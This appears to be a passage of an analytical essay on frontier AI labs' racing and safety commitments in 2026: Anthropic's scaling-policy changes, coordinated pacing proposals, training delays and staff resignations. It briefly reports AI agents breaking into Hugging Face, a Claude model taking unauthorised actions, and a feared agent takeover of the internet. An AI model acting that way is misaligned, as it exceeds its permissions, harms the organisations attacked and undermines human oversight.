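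Outsiders cannot check the conclusion, because METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The harm from accelerating the race depends heavily on that division. If safety research had also doubled its pace, 2026 would produce as much safety work as two earlier years, and much of the harm would disappear. If AI helped mainly with capabilities, nearly all of the harm would remain.

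Before METR published its review, Anthropic had given different public and private accounts of its speed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it said it might plausibly have passed that point. The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

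Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The scaling laws he helped publish in 2020 gave rivals a roadmap of that kind. The new secrecy probably does reduce how much Anthropic's work speeds up rivals, but a company with no interest in safety would also keep these details secret.

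METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the estimate does not show that Anthropic sped up anyone else. The whole field had been speeding up. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven mainly by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI is also trying to automate AI research, so much of the speed-up would probably have happened without Anthropic.

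The estimate matters more for the future. Suppose that a dangerous capability is four years away at Anthropic's old pace. With AI assistance, Anthropic would work at twice that pace and reach the capability in two years. Without it, Anthropic would work at 1.2 times the old pace and take three years and four months, so AI assistance would bring the danger forward by 16 months. If Anthropic is also ahead of its rivals, most of that change applies to the whole world, because the danger begins when the first lab reaches the capability.

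### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic can point to its influence on other labs as a counterweight to this added speed. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it committed not to release models above certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards. Amodei hoped that competitors would feel pressure to make similar promises and that governments would eventually make them binding. TIME noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released similar policies by mid-2024.

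Anthropic's example was probably one of several reasons other labs wrote safety frameworks. Before its AI Safety Summit in 2023, the British government asked leading companies to describe their policies on responsible scaling, and OpenAI and DeepMind published theirs soon afterwards. METR also helps companies develop such policies (METR, 2025). Anthropic's founders deserve some credit for the government's request, since the company's staff had been promoting the idea in Britain and the United States, but other labs might have written some kind of framework anyway.

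The value of the frameworks is also disputed. A month after joining Anthropic's trust, Christiano argued that even the early policies meaningfully reduced risk and made effective regulation more likely, but that they were no substitute for regulation and that a well-enforced global pause would reduce risk further. Critics replied that the policies left out basic parts of risk management that are standard in other industries, and that the name "responsible scaling policy" implied that scaling could be done responsibly. Anthropic's first policy promised to define each new safety level before reaching the one below it. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under its third level without having publicly defined the fourth. It explained that a later version of the policy had replaced that promise. Several labs weakened their frameworks further in 2026.

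Other practices have spread from safety-minded researchers to the rest of the industry, with mixed effects. Training models on human feedback made them less likely to give harmful answers, but it also made them useful enough to sell. Research on the inner workings of AI models, which Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah championed, attracted many new safety researchers, though critics doubt that it will scale to the most capable systems. Job candidates may also spread safety practices. Amodei says they press rival companies to copy Anthropic's, but he is the only source for this.

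A rough calculation indicates how much acceleration the frameworks could offset. Suppose the overall risk of catastrophe is 30%, and the frameworks prevent one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, because labs notice the danger and hold the model back. If Anthropic's example accounts for a third of that 3-point reduction, it lowers the risk by 1 point. That equals the effect of about two and a half months of extra safety work, if each year of such work lowers the risk by 5 points. To offset two years of acceleration, the frameworks would have to prevent one catastrophe in three, even if Anthropic's example accounted for their entire effect.

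These numbers are assumptions, but they give a sense of scale. If Anthropic as a company has brought dangerous AI forward by only a few months, the frameworks might roughly cancel the harm. If one also counts the founders' work at OpenAI, the acceleration might amount to years, in which case the frameworks are very unlikely to cancel it. They could still be worth much more if they lead to binding laws.

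### Belief and money

Even if the critics are right that these people accelerated AI, they may not have done so because they thought their own lab was safer. By Hao's account, OpenAI's leaders backed GPT-3 for different reasons. Amodei wanted a lead over less careful rivals, Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. The others might have approved the same project even if Amodei had cared nothing for safety.

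Google's hesitation suggests that money alone did not start the race. Google had the chips, the researchers and the transformer, but its leaders weren't convinced that a giant language model was worth the cost. Many OpenAI researchers had doubts too, but Amodei and the company's other leaders were willing to bet on scaling. Amodei also believed that his own lab would be safer, but that is a separate belief, and an absolute optimist who was equally sure about scaling might have built GPT-3 just as quickly.

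After ChatGPT showed that AI could sell, companies didn't need any special belief to join in. Google and Meta committed far more resources to language models, and Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large ones. Anthropic's growth since then is what one would expect from a successful business. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue has grown about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold at OpenAI. A company growing that fast has strong commercial reasons to train better models, whatever its founders believe about their rivals.

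The two motives also reinforce each other. A reputation for safety helped Anthropic win its first investors and helps it attract researchers, who build better models, which bring in money for more computing power. Without the founders' belief, the company's finances would therefore have been different too. Separating the effects of the two motives requires cases where they favor opposite choices, and the decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is the only clear case among these four episodes.

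## How the labs respond to chances to slow down

In 2026 the frontier labs had several chances to slow down, alone or together. The entry model predicts that an absolute optimist will see little reason to take them. A comparative optimist who is sure rivals will carry on will refuse to stop alone but welcome a slowdown that binds everyone. A company that cares only about profit might make the same offers as the comparative optimist, so how much each lab gave up by taking a step also matters.

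### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include this promise.

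The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the total risk depends on all developers. It says that if one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

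A comparative optimist who thinks AI is inevitable would reason this way. As in the entry model, the absolute level of risk is no longer decisive. A 30% risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's next model would have been a reason to stop under the old policy, but it may not be under the new one if rivals are about to release something worse. thezvi put this more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

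The old promise to pause was weaker than it looked, however, because a footnote contained an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how the clause grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The policy therefore took rivals into account 16 months before the pause promise disappeared. Until this February, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and reserved the right to relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will tighten them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard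 already in place when it made this change.

Williams and Freund report another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. They conclude that admitting the constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have kept, but they also think a real pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious.

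Some people outside the company had taken the promise literally. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. If so, those employees either had not read the footnote or did not think it mattered.

### The conditions under which Anthropic will still delay

In an appendix, Anthropic lists commitments that depend on its competitors. The two that involve delay apply to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

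- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
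- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Comparative optimism predicts that a lab would promise to delay while it is in the lead. A lab that is well ahead can wait without giving a more dangerous rival a better chance of winning, whereas an absolute optimist would see no point in waiting. But a lab with a two-month lead can wait at most two months before it loses that lead. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a scenario on LessWrong, imagines Anthropic in this position, losing perhaps $2 billion of its market value for each day it pauses. At that rate, using up the whole lead would cost about $120 billion, and the scenario predicts that the company would try the cheapest fixes before stopping a training run.

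The condition that every competitor be safe is harder to meet. Suppose Anthropic has five close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of there being strong evidence that its safeguards are good enough. The chance of such evidence for all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. One careless lab would release Anthropic from the promise, just as one optimist can trigger the unilateralist's curse. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition holds.

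In the entry model, a founder loses her main reason to compete once her lab is no longer safer than its rivals. OpenAI's Charter is roughly consistent with that conclusion, but Anthropic promises only to catch up with safer rivals on safety and then keep competing. Its leaders must therefore have some other reason to stay, such as the benefits of AI, their influence on the industry or the business itself.

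A comparative optimist, an absolute optimist and a profit-seeking company would all have been glad to drop the pause promise. The conditional commitments are only weak evidence of comparative optimism, because they require no action until the conditions are met. Williams and Freund suggest a better test. If the problem is that acting alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should push hard for rules that bind every lab. In March, they thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument required.

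### Offers to slow down together

Anthropic's call in June for a coordinated pause mechanism partly answered that criticism. OraCore's blog post *Anthropic is right* describes the idea as a slowdown in which each lab could verify that its rivals had actually paused. Comparative optimism predicts this kind of offer.

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a one-sentence letter asking the US government to help build tools for verifiably slowing AI development. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* counted more than 1,290 signatures, including those of Amodei, Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic endorsed the letter and said its own research on recursive self-improvement showed the need for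 such tools. OpenAI also supported the letter, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down. A comparative optimist should sign such a letter, but an absolute optimist could also sign it as a precaution, since it committed no company to anything.

In 2023, Altman complained that an earlier letter of this kind, which called for a six-month pause, missed most of the technical nuance. In July 2026, however, he said on a podcast that progress might have to slow so that society could prepare. Inc. Russia reports that he thought the main difficulty was finding a way to do this without shutting out smaller competitors or making the leading labs appear to collude. It links his change of mind partly to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which he said had affected him more than any earlier incident.

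Altman's change of mind fits either absolute or comparative optimism. An absolute optimist would change his mind this way if he learned that AI was more dangerous than he had thought. But the break-in was also bad news about OpenAI in particular. A comparative optimist who learns that his own lab is less safe than he believed sees a smaller safety gap between it and its rivals, so he too has more reason to slow down.

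### Amodei's September plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

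He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

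Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and left limits on speed to agreements with other companies and governments. This division is close to what comparative optimism predicts. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, so a company with no interest in safety might also accept the plan.

Amodei's reading of the Hugging Face attack is more informative. He wrote that every frontier lab should act as if the attack had happened to it, and noted that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. A comparative optimist could instead have taken the attack as proof that OpenAI was even more dangerous than he had thought, and so as a reason to beat OpenAI.

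He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries safety researchers, which left little to do with the extra time. By 2026 he thought another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, losing a month of safety work to competition does more harm now than it did in 2023. Every lab, including his own, therefore does more harm by racing, and a lab that was worth having at the frontier in 2023 might no longer be.

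Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* says the essay set off a rare wave of agreement among rival lab chiefs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. He stressed that this did not mean stopping, but accepted that it meant going more slowly than OpenAI could. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and said that labs need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting. This goes further than the inevitability belief would suggest, because someone who held that belief firmly would doubt the value of acting first.

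Altman was less certain in private. According to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he told employees in a company-wide meeting that same week that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps with several other labs, but that some labs might refuse.

### Pauses after incidents

Both companies also slowed down without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI paused the training of one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it later called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused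 a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) connects the pause with two incidents the company had reported in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

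These pauses required more of the labs than signing a letter, but they are weak evidence about anyone's beliefs. A company whose agents have broken into other organisations' computers risks lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers, so a prudent firm might stop and repair its systems even if it had no view about extinction. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, as well as dangerous. However, the pauses are evidence against a version of absolute optimism in which the labs see no serious danger in their own models.

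### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

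Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company had also postponed some model launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak.

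Neither kind of optimism, in its simple form, would lead a lab to delay. An absolute optimist would see no need to, and a comparative optimist who expects rivals to carry on would fear losing ground to them. Anthropic's policy probably did not require the delay either, because the promise to delay applies when no competitor is close, and Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

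A delay can make sense if the founder expects the extra time to lower her own lab's risk. Suppose a lab has a 25% chance of coming first, and the risk is 30% if it does and 40% if a rival does. If a six-week delay cuts its chance of coming first to 23%, the total risk rises by 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 percentage points. But if the delay also lowers the risk from the lab's own AI by 0.9 points, that reduces the total by 0.23 × 0.9, or about 0.21 points. This slightly outweighs the increase, so the lab should wait.

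In the same example, a lab that thought itself 30 points safer than its rivals could justify the six-week delay only if it made the lab's AI about 2.6 points safer. The safer a lab thinks it is than its rivals, the harder it is to justify a delay that they do not share. Anthropic's decision therefore suggests its leaders think that they are only moderately safer than their rivals, that six weeks would make their AI much safer, or that the delay would reduce their lead only slightly.

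### How much the delays slowed development

The last possibility is serious. According to the Russian magazine Profile, Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it. If Anthropic was developing its models twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR estimated, it could stop all work for six weeks and still make almost 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before.

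Doubts about the delay appeared on LessWrong within hours. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have moved its computing power to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking whether Anthropic had really scheduled a training run for November and how it used its chips instead. But thezvi thinks the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

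OpenAI and Anthropic also continued to release advanced models despite their public calls to slow down, according to a Washington Post report from the autumn cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. OpenAI's own figures show a large improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further one in its next internal model, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Progress continued despite the pauses, though it might have been faster without them.

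### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

The figures come from an essay Pachocki published on 22 November. He proposed limits that every developer would promise not to cross until it could monitor AI better. He wanted to base them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and its perplexity is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

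OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, measured on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and that Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the 0.76 model about 47%, and the new capabilities are expected at about 50%. Pachocki does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

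His proposal set no initial limit and no date. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks different labs' scores are not directly comparable. Each developer uses its own data, so one that wanted to stay under a limit might choose a test that made its model look weaker. The measure also misses progress made after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although they came almost three years apart, so a limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Pachocki acknowledged this kind of weakness and wanted other measurements alongside perplexity.

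Comparative optimism predicts that a lab will offer to stop at a limit that everyone else accepts. OpenAI gave up little by making its offer, because it named no limit and no other developer was reported to have agreed. It did give up something by publishing the figures, because rivals learned how far its pretraining had advanced. Anthropic had made the opposite choice in the same season, when it removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's review of Anthropic's pace.

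Altman and Brockman expanded on the proposal in a statement on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay. They wrote that there should be limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people, and that developers should have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman wanted common standards partly so that developers who put safety first would not lose out. Anthropic had given almost the same reason for weakening its policy in February.

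They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. A comparative optimist who was certain that others would build superintelligence would have no reason to make this promise alone. The promise therefore counts against a purely comparative view, as does Amodei's promise to stop. Neither OpenAI nor Amodei has said what evidence would require them to act on their promises.

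### Amodei's proposal for laws

Amodei wants legislation instead of a voluntary agreement. His outline would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release, and could hold back models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. States could go further than the federal law, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

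A founder who believes his lab is safer than its rivals should prefer laws to voluntary limits, because the labs he trusts least are the most likely to stay out of a voluntary agreement. OpenAI had also become more open to laws. In July, according to Inc. Russia, it still opposed direct government regulation of models and wanted independent industry bodies to check them. In September, Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements.

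Anthropic also began to apply parts of its proposal to itself. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable successors. The table compares what Anthropic does on its own with what Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

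| Measure | Anthropic alone | Every frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Working with them since the autumn | Required |
| Wait before a new model helps build its successor | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days |
| Training without adequate safeguards | Next model delayed by at least six weeks | Regulators can block it |
| Complete stop | Only if safe AI proves impossible | Rejected as infeasible and undesirable |

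The waiting period gives the clearest comparison because the measure is the same whether or not rivals have to follow it. Amodei would accept a wait four to six times as long as the 14 days already adopted if everyone had to observe it. If a lab trained a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep it from using its newest model in this research about 16% of the time, and the longer wait would do so 67% to 100% of the time. The research would slow by less than that, because the lab could still use the previous model. Adopting the 14-day wait shows that Amodei doesn't think unilateral restraint is worthless, and he isn't an absolute optimist either, since he would then have no reason to want the longer wait.

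His rejection of a complete stop is harder to explain. An agreement that included authoritarian states would remove his fear that they might build AI first, but not his other objections. thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it covered every relevant party, and presumes he would still say no. If so, his opposition rests partly on his belief that AI can be made safe enough, and less on distrust of rivals than is usually assumed.

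### The share sale

Critics attribute Anthropic's restraint to commercial interest. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the company's calls for a slowdown are part of a longer strategy to strengthen its market position by building a reputation for safety. That strategy also includes its early work for the US military and its public limits on that work. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for a share sale before their leaders called for pacing in September. A company about to sell shares may want to look responsible, and rules that slow the whole industry could also protect its lead from newcomers.

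The timing of the November delay fits this explanation less well. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. If he had meant it to attract buyers, announcing it before the sale would have worked better. But a company that expected investors to dislike the delay would have had a reason to wait until after the sale.

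Investors did not seem to dislike the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. They had already recovered from $73.85 on 25 November to about $92, so the delay may not explain the rise, but nothing in the share price suggested that six weeks without pretraining had seriously harmed the company. The LessWrong scenario of a pause that costs $2 billion a day has not yet been properly tested.

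The most detailed defence of Anthropic came from a LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, who pointed out that moving researchers from capabilities to safety also has drawbacks. He thinks the company's position is rational for anyone who expects an 80% chance of a good outcome if they build AI quickly themselves and 60% if a rival does. This explains the offers of joint restraint, but it explains a unilateral six-week delay only if that is too short for the company to lose its lead.

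Another commenter, Afterimage, doubted that Amodei would announce a fake pause, because he would be sacrificing people's trust in Anthropic for a very small gain. Afterimage made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when the gain from cheating would be much larger. Similarly, a lab that really gives up six weeks in 2026 has not yet shown that it would do so when it believed the race was about to end.

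## What employees and former employees report

The labs' public offers and delays show only part of what their staff believe. In 2026 several people who had worked at Anthropic or OpenAI described their beliefs, some as they resigned and others while still employed.

### A researcher who had worked at both labs

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post in which he explained why. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence.

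He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understand the stakes, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly", so they think they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. On this account, many people at OpenAI are absolute optimists or have not thought much about the danger, while people at Anthropic are comparative optimists who also expect the race to continue without them.

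Coxon is one of the few people who can compare the two labs from experience, though he presumably knew the pretraining teams best. His description could be right about many people at OpenAI, but it doesn't fit at least one senior person, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) reported that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

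Coxon mainly disputed the inevitability belief, and did not claim that Anthropic was no safer than OpenAI. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more viable, and he asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He was less hopeful about a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. In the entry model, a founder who expected a 30% risk from her own lab had to be more than 95% sure that rivals would build. Someone who thinks AI is that dangerous can therefore turn against a lab over a modest doubt about inevitability, without changing his mind about which lab is safer.

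Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the founders do not believe their own warnings, though Coxon named nobody.

### Staying with an estimate above 10%

Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon but did not resign from Anthropic. In his reply, he estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade and said the company was trying its best. He said that he and others at the company worry about this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He added that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

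Hubinger is clearly not an absolute optimist. His reply is weaker evidence of comparative optimism, because he could think Anthropic is trying its best without thinking its rivals are trying less hard.

His decision to stay doesn't settle the matter either, because an employee faces a different choice from a founder. Suppose Anthropic's existence raises the total risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but one safety researcher's work there lowers it by 0.1 points. That researcher does good by staying, even though the world would be better off without the company. Hubinger's work depends on access to capable models. In 2023, a Vox reporter watched him plan a version of Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to find out whether standard training would remove that goal.

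Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so he and Hubinger could have held the same beliefs about AI and Anthropic. Given those beliefs, it could have been sensible for Coxon to leave and for Hubinger to stay.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon. He had joined in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he had left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He dated the letter 26 November and updated it on 1 December.

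Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's good intentions can themselves cause harm, which he calls the paradox of competitive altruism. His argument has five steps:

1. People at Anthropic think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, so keeping it ahead seems to be a duty.
2. A safety measure that might cost Anthropic its position then has a moral price as well as a commercial one, and compromises on safety become easier to justify.
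3. Much of the company's case for advancing the frontier depends on not trusting anyone else to lead.
4. Evidence that a rival has become more responsible weakens that case, so people at Anthropic have a reason to doubt the evidence.
5. Any agreement to slow down will involve judgment calls that require some trust between the labs, so this doubt makes an agreement harder to reach.

For the second step, he points to changes in Anthropic's strategy. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also cites the end of its promise to pause unilaterally, and its reversal of a decision to stop offering zero data retention, under which it does not store certain customers' data. A company that cared only about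 profit might have made the same changes, so they do not show that altruism was the cause.

His evidence for the fourth step is partly his own experience. The thought that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse deeply unsettled him, and it became harder to dismiss as Anthropic's competitors came to share its concerns. He describes a position in which "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He recognised how far this had affected his reasoning only after he left. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him as calling his earlier attitude to Sam Altman "far too cynical".

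### The response to OpenAI's figures

Zarkesh tests his argument on OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures alongside its proposal for shared limits. He calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI gave up closely guarded information without assurance that rivals would do the same. Amodei mentioned it in one sentence of an essay of about 4,000 words, according to Sina Finance (2026), a Chinese outlet that summarised the letter. Zarkesh considers this dismissive and notes that Amodei did not say whether Anthropic would publish its own figures.

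A single sentence is weak evidence of distrust. Amodei published his essay only eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, and he may have had technical doubts about perplexity, as Zarkesh acknowledges. Zarkesh also accepts that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that suits its own competitive position. Altman and Brockman didn't mention Anthropic's proposed speed limits or its recent concessions on safety in their essay of the same day. Both companies may discount each other's efforts in the way Zarkesh describes, or their executives may have been busy and simply written about their own plans.

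### What he credits and what he blames

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company attracts altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He praises its alignment research, its work with politicians and its efforts to make AI's risks better known. He says it deserves a great deal of credit for accepting outside evaluators, delaying its next pretraining run and moving researchers to safety work.

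But he finds the company's overall effect hard to justify. He believes it has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by helping Chinese developers through *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs), and by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects. As a former team leader at Anthropic, he could observe the first directly, but the third depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done otherwise. He considers the damage to cooperation more serious than the acceleration, and blames it on Anthropic's hawkish attitude to its competitors and to China.

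He thinks Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to do good, and he does not ask it to close. He also thinks that justifying its existence no longer requires a low opinion of its rivals. According to IT Home (2026), a Chinese site relaying a Business Insider report, he urged Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

Amodei had answered a related criticism in October, when Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed actions that seemed to contradict the company's stated caution. One was its comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is close to the first step of Zarkesh's argument. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied by listing choices that had cost the company money, such as strictly filtering biological information, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial,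 but thinks other considerations forced some of these choices.

Amodei's list is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic cares only about money, but a weaker one to Zarkesh, who accepts that the company makes sacrifices. The delay of Mythos helps his case most, because holding back a model risks the company's lead. The refusal to sell to Chinese companies also keeps a product from possible competitors, so a lab that felt a duty to stay ahead might have done the same.

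### A safety gap that doesn't shrink

In the entry model, a founder whose lab carries a 30% risk should stop racing if her rival's risk falls from 40% to 32%, because her lab would then add more risk (1 percentage point) than it removes (0.5 points).

If Zarkesh is right, she may never reach that conclusion. Suppose she credits the rival with only 5 of its 8 points of improvement. She then believes that the gap is 5 points and that her lab, with its one in four chance of winning, removes 1.25 points of risk, which is enough to justify continuing. Even a mild bias can keep her going, because she needs to dismiss only a little more than a quarter of the rival's progress.

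Better information about rivals could later correct the selection effect at founding. In Zarkesh's account, the need to justify building is a separate problem that interferes with this correction.

An absolute optimist isn't building because of her rivals' faults, so she has no such reason to think badly of them. Comparative optimism could do more harm in this respect. A comparative optimist should in theory welcome a joint slowdown, but Zarkesh expects reasonable objections to almost any particular scheme, and thinks even Anthropic may find it hard to separate those objections from its competitive interests. A lab could sincerely want an agreement in general and still reject every specific proposal.

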